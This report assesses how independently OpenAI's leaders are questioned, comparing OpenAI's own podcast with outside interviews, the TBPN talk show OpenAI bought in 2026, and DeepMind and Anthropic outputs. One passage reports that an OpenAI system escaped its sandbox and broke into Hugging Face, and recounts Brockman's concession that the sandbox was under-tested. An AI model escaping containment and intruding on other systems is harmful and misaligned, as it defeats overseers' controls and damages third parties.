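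In Episode 1, Altman discussed the New York Times's ongoing lawsuit against OpenAI for using the newspaper's articles to train models without permission. According to BriefRead, he concentrated on another part of the case, the newspaper's request that OpenAI keep users' data beyond the usual 30 days. He called this a "crazy overreach" and hoped it would start a wider conversation about privacy and AI. The point was fair to users, but it also presented OpenAI as their protector. BriefRead's summary doesn't mention copyright. The summary is too short to prove that Mayne never asked about it, though the episode's whole chapter on the lawsuit lasts only about two and a half minutes.

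Altman got a different reception later that month on Hard Fork, the New York Times's technology podcast, which Kevin Roose and Casey Newton were recording in front of an audience. PC Gamer's *OpenAI execs whine about the New York Times lawsuit* describes how he walked on early and demanded to know whether they would discuss "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". The retort, which PC Gamer put in its headline, was that it must be really hard when someone does something with your data that you don't want them to, which brought the conversation back to the copyright claim. Hard Fork was independent of OpenAI, but it was hardly neutral either, because its publisher was suing the company.

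The OpenAI Files, a dossier critics compiled on Altman's conduct and the company's safety record, are a weaker test of the podcast than they might seem. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) covered the dossier on 20 June 2025, two days after Episode 1, so Mayne can't reasonably have asked about it in that interview. Mowshowitz also pointed out that much of it had already been reported, and he valued it mainly as a collection to show people who had missed the individual stories.

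Later episodes had no such excuse. The dossier covers, for instance, the departure of more than half of OpenAI's safety staff and exit agreements that threatened the equity of former employees who criticised the company. Altman and Brockman returned to the show, but nothing in the public listings suggests that any episode discussed these matters. The omission is unsurprising, since few companies would use their own podcast to examine accusations against their chief executive.

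The best comparison comes from 2026, when an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The podcast did not cover the incident, but by then it had almost stopped releasing episodes, and the motor-racing episode was the only new one in five months.

OpenAI's leaders answered questions about the hack elsewhere. Altman discussed it on an outside podcast that came out on 1 September, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Brockman discussed it with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Thompson told him that OpenAI hadn't seemed "particularly concerned about cybersecurity" and asked why the company hadn't acted sooner.

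Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox. Thompson cut in to say that OpenAI clearly hadn't tested it well enough. Brockman moved on to the company's preparations, including a programme it had announced in February to give trusted users access to its cybersecurity models. Thompson interrupted again to say that OpenAI had talked about all this in February but hadn't pointed its models at its own sandbox. Brockman eventually conceded that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time", though he thought weaker models would have achieved less. He also said that OpenAI had since changed how it operates and moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

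Thompson never got a plain explanation of why nobody had found the hole in the sandbox, though he got a partial concession by returning to the point twice after Brockman had answered. Mayne's question to Awan about the wall was just as pointed, but he asked it only once.

Stratechery's interview with Brockman was independent of OpenAI, but its timing still followed the company's launch schedule. Thompson published it on 4 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Astra model with Brockman as the launch's main public representative. They chatted about Brockman's school plays and his first paid job, as a gingerbread man at a Christmas concert, and Thompson ended by congratulating him on Astra.

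Altman and Brockman also appeared together on Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, where they discussed the company's restructuring, the end of Sora and Elon Musk's lawsuit. The hosts billed it as the pair's first "media podcast" together, a description that excludes their joint appearance on Episode 8 of OpenAI's own show. These appearances are good evidence against the claim that OpenAI's leaders use the podcast to avoid outside interviewers, but they are less help to a listener who hears only Mayne's interviews.

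## How the podcast compares with TBPN, Google DeepMind's podcast and Anthropic's videos

Other AI developers also publish interviews. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a podcast with a host from outside the company, and Anthropic films its researchers in conversation with colleagues. OpenAI also owns a second show, TBPN, a daily technology talk show that it bought in April 2026.

| Show | Who asks the questions | Who answers | Failures and risks |
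|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Podcast | Andrew Mayne, a former employee | Mostly OpenAI staff, with some partners and customers | Some past flaws, such as sycophancy |
| TBPN | Its founders, John Coogan and Jordi Hays | Executives, investors and journalists from many organisations | Industry news, including a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind: The Podcast | Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster | Mostly Google DeepMind staff | A 2024 episode with the company's head of AI safety and alignment |
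| Anthropic's videos | Anthropic employees | Their colleagues | Research on why models hallucinate or flatter |

TBPN has had by far the most press attention in 2026, because OpenAI promised in writing to leave it alone.

### What OpenAI bought and what it promised

TBPN stands for Technology Business Programming Network. According to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026), Coogan and Hays, who had both founded start-ups, began the show in October 2024 as a weekly podcast called Technology Brothers. In March 2025 they turned it into a three-hour live broadcast every weekday. An NPR report, Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), describes the show as a mix of friendly interviews, industry gossip and celebrations of funding rounds, which the hosts mark by banging a giant gong.

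About 70,000 people watch a typical episode of TBPN. That audience is tiny by television standards, but it includes many founders, investors and executives. Altman called the show his "favorite tech show". He had also invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent, more than a decade earlier.

Neither OpenAI nor TBPN disclosed the price of the acquisition, which the Financial Times put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a lot for a company with eleven staff and about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025. Estimates of what TBPN might have earned in 2026 differ. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* gives a target of $15 million, while The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage is to* gives more than $30 million. Axios connects its figure to the hiring of TBPN's president in 2025, so it may be an older target.

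Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced the purchase of TBPN to staff on 2 April. In her message, which OpenAI (2026) published, she promised that TBPN would keep running its programming, choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and called this independence "foundational to their credibility". She also wrote that TBPN would belong to OpenAI's Strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane. She said she couldn't wait to use the team's talent for communications and marketing "outside of the show".

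Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, though several commentators called him its head of communications or public relations. His background explains why they cared. Malik (2026) described him as OpenAI's "chief political operative", a veteran of the Clinton White House who later built Fairshake, a political fund that spent heavily against opponents of cryptocurrency. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that a magazine account of the crypto campaign stunned some OpenAI employees who hadn't known his history.

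OpenAI also decided to wind down TBPN's advertising business. Google had been among the sponsors, with a deal to promote its Gemini models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) asked whether OpenAI's rivals would keep buying advertisements. Closing the business made that question moot and freed the hosts from having to please sponsors, but left OpenAI as their main source of money.

### Whether the promises conflict

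The Decoder argued that the show can't be independent, however much editorial freedom it starts with, because OpenAI pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace staff at any time. It thought OpenAI couldn't promise both free reporting and integration into corporate communications.

The contract partly meets this objection. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reproduces a list of its terms that someone had posted online. OpenAI may not influence whom TBPN books or what it covers, direct its editorial calendar, or control its planning documents. It may not "materially alter, discontinue, or rebrand" the show, and it has no rights to the hosts' likenesses. These terms are more specific than most such promises, and a company that planned to dictate questions would have little reason to agree to them.

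The listed terms don't cover salaries, budgets or dismissals, which were what worried The Decoder. Even if Lehane never gives a host instructions, the host still knows who decides next year's budget. If OpenAI broke a term, the people best placed to complain would be its own employees.

Mowshowitz granted that the contract "says the right things" but didn't believe it would matter. He wrote that a media acquisition reporting to Lehane "is already dead", and he compared the result to state media, which can be entertaining and well made. His post also collects reactions from others who follow AI policy, including Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Bores suggested that the hosts could prove their independence from Lehane by inviting him on.

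Lehane answered the doubters in Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), saying that the commitment to independence was built into the agreement. He added that the more independent the show was, and the more people recognised this, "the more effective it's going to be". This is a sensible reason for OpenAI to leave TBPN alone most of the time, since a show that people dismiss as advertising is worth little to its owner. But he was defending independence as a way to make the show effective, so his argument protects the hosts least when a story would hurt OpenAI more than a loss of credibility would.

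OpenAI also appealed to precedent in its newsletter, which Soni and Lamba quoted for Reuters. It said that large companies had long owned news organisations, and cited Microsoft's part in creating MSNBC and Bloomberg LP's ownership of Bloomberg News. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products, Buys Tech-Industry Talk* (2026) used a similar precedent sarcastically, predicting that TBPN would stay as independent as The Washington Post under Jeff Bezos. These examples show that corporate ownership is common, but they are less useful for judging a show that mainly covers its owner's industry and is managed by the person in charge of its owner's public affairs.

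The historian Margaret O'Mara, who studies technology and politics at the University of Washington, told NPR that the purchase was "a double edged sword", because people who see an outlet as "just being a company organ" may take its messages less seriously. She compared it with Future, a short-lived website from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued instead that viewers don't care "who signs the checks" as long as the people they trust keep producing something worth watching. Both could be right about different viewers. Investors who watch for gossip about start-ups may not mind who owns the show, but someone who wants to know whether OpenAI is telling the truth has good reason to care about its ownership.

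M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and former TechCrunch journalist, thought most of the alarm missed the point. In *OpenAI's Soft Power Play*, he argued that turning TBPN into a propaganda arm would be "dumb" because it would obviously backfire, and unnecessary because the hosts already covered AI more positively than most of the press. On this reading, the promise of independence is sincere and requires OpenAI to give up very little.

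The claim that TBPN was friendly before the sale is well supported. Defector called it "every public-relations representative's dream" and said its popularity rested on deference to its guests. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quoted, also noted that the show had never been particularly critical. But Hays, one of the hosts, said in OpenAI's announcement that they had been "critical of the industry at times". In the same statement, he looked forward to moving "from commentary to real impact" in how the technology is distributed and understood, which is odd given that he intends to keep commenting.

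Siegler expected the purchase to change the guest list. He doubted that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and a past guest, would return soon. Axios suggested that TBPN could become more like ordinary company media, with OpenAI's partners and investors as guests. The OpenAI Podcast's outside guests roughly fit that description.

The purchase suggests that OpenAI didn't see its own podcast as a substitute for TBPN. Simo wrote that OpenAI had bought TBPN "rather than trying to recreate that ourselves", and didn't mention Mayne's show, which was then almost ten months old and had reached 15 episodes. TBPN had a daily audience, guests from rival companies and a reputation earned without OpenAI, none of which the podcast could offer. There is no evidence that the purchase caused the podcast's later slowdown.

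### What has happened since

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was an early test of TBPN's independence under OpenAI's ownership. During the first week, the hosts interviewed Mike Isaac, who was covering the case for The New York Times, even though the newspaper was also suing OpenAI.

The questions were mild. In TBPN's published transcript, much of the first half is about the queue outside the courthouse, the spectators, the judge's sense of humour and whether jurors might bet on the verdict. One host summarised Musk's case fairly, including the slogan "you can't steal a charity", and asked how useful it was. Isaac thought the atmosphere of a jury trial might favour Musk. He also gave OpenAI's reply, that Musk had known about its plans all along and was suing because his own AI company had fallen behind. Neither host then asked which side had the better evidence.

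The hosts didn't take OpenAI's side either. Isaac had broken the news of Musk's testimony about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The testimony suggested that Musk's company had partly done this with OpenAI's technology, and anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI's opponent could have used it. Instead, one of the hosts explained Musk's defence with the analogy of a carmaker driving a rival's car without taking it apart.

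The more obvious fault is that nobody mentions in the first half of the conversation that OpenAI owns the show, and TBPN's written description of the recording omits it too. Regular viewers would have known, but TBPN published the interview separately, where someone interested in the trial but unfamiliar with the show could easily find it.

OpenAI has also begun to use the team outside the show, as Simo said it would. Tyler Cosgrove, a co-host and TBPN's head of engineering, spoke in OpenAI Academy's *On the air with AI*, a session about how TBPN works behind the scenes. The other speaker, Evan Hirsch, helps lead OpenAI's efforts to get news organisations to adopt its technology. Cosgrove therefore presents a show about the AI industry and has also helped with OpenAI's outreach to journalists. This is consistent with the contract, which lets TBPN choose its own outside appearances.

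In November 2026, Everything-PR still listed the same two hosts and three-hour format, with the show still reporting to Lehane. OpenAI has therefore kept the visible parts of its promise for seven months. A harder test would be a long, well-informed interview about one of OpenAI's own failures, with a guest willing to be blunt.

### An outside host or a research subject

Hannah Fry has presented Google DeepMind's podcast since it began in 2019. She is a professor of mathematics at Cambridge and a familiar BBC broadcaster, and had already written *Hello World*, a book about what algorithms do well and badly. Unlike Mayne, she never worked as an engineer for the company whose staff she interviews. Her reputation depends mostly on her work elsewhere, so she would have something to lose if listeners decided she was a mouthpiece. Google DeepMind still controls what it publishes.

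In a 2024 episode on AI safety, Fry interviewed Anca Dragan, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment. Dragan is well qualified to explain the company's precautions, but she is also responsible for them. Having an outside host doesn't make up for the lack of an outside expert who thinks those precautions are inadequate.

In Anthropic's videos, employees interview other employees. In *What should an AI's personality be?* (2024), Stuart Ritchie, who works on the company's research communications, interviews Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character. In *Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think* (2025), three researchers talk to a colleague about what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They also discuss why models hallucinate and flatter people, faults that a product manager might prefer to avoid discussing.

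The OpenAI Podcast has the same owner and host from one episode to the next, so comparing episodes gives a rough test of how much the subject affects frankness. The episodes on advertising and the supposed AI bubble, where revenue was at stake, contain no admission as frank as Jason Wolfe's about the Model Spec's confidentiality rule. Three episodes are too few to settle the question, but Wolfe was a researcher explaining a technical problem, and he spoke frankly without an outside host or a contract to protect the interviewer.
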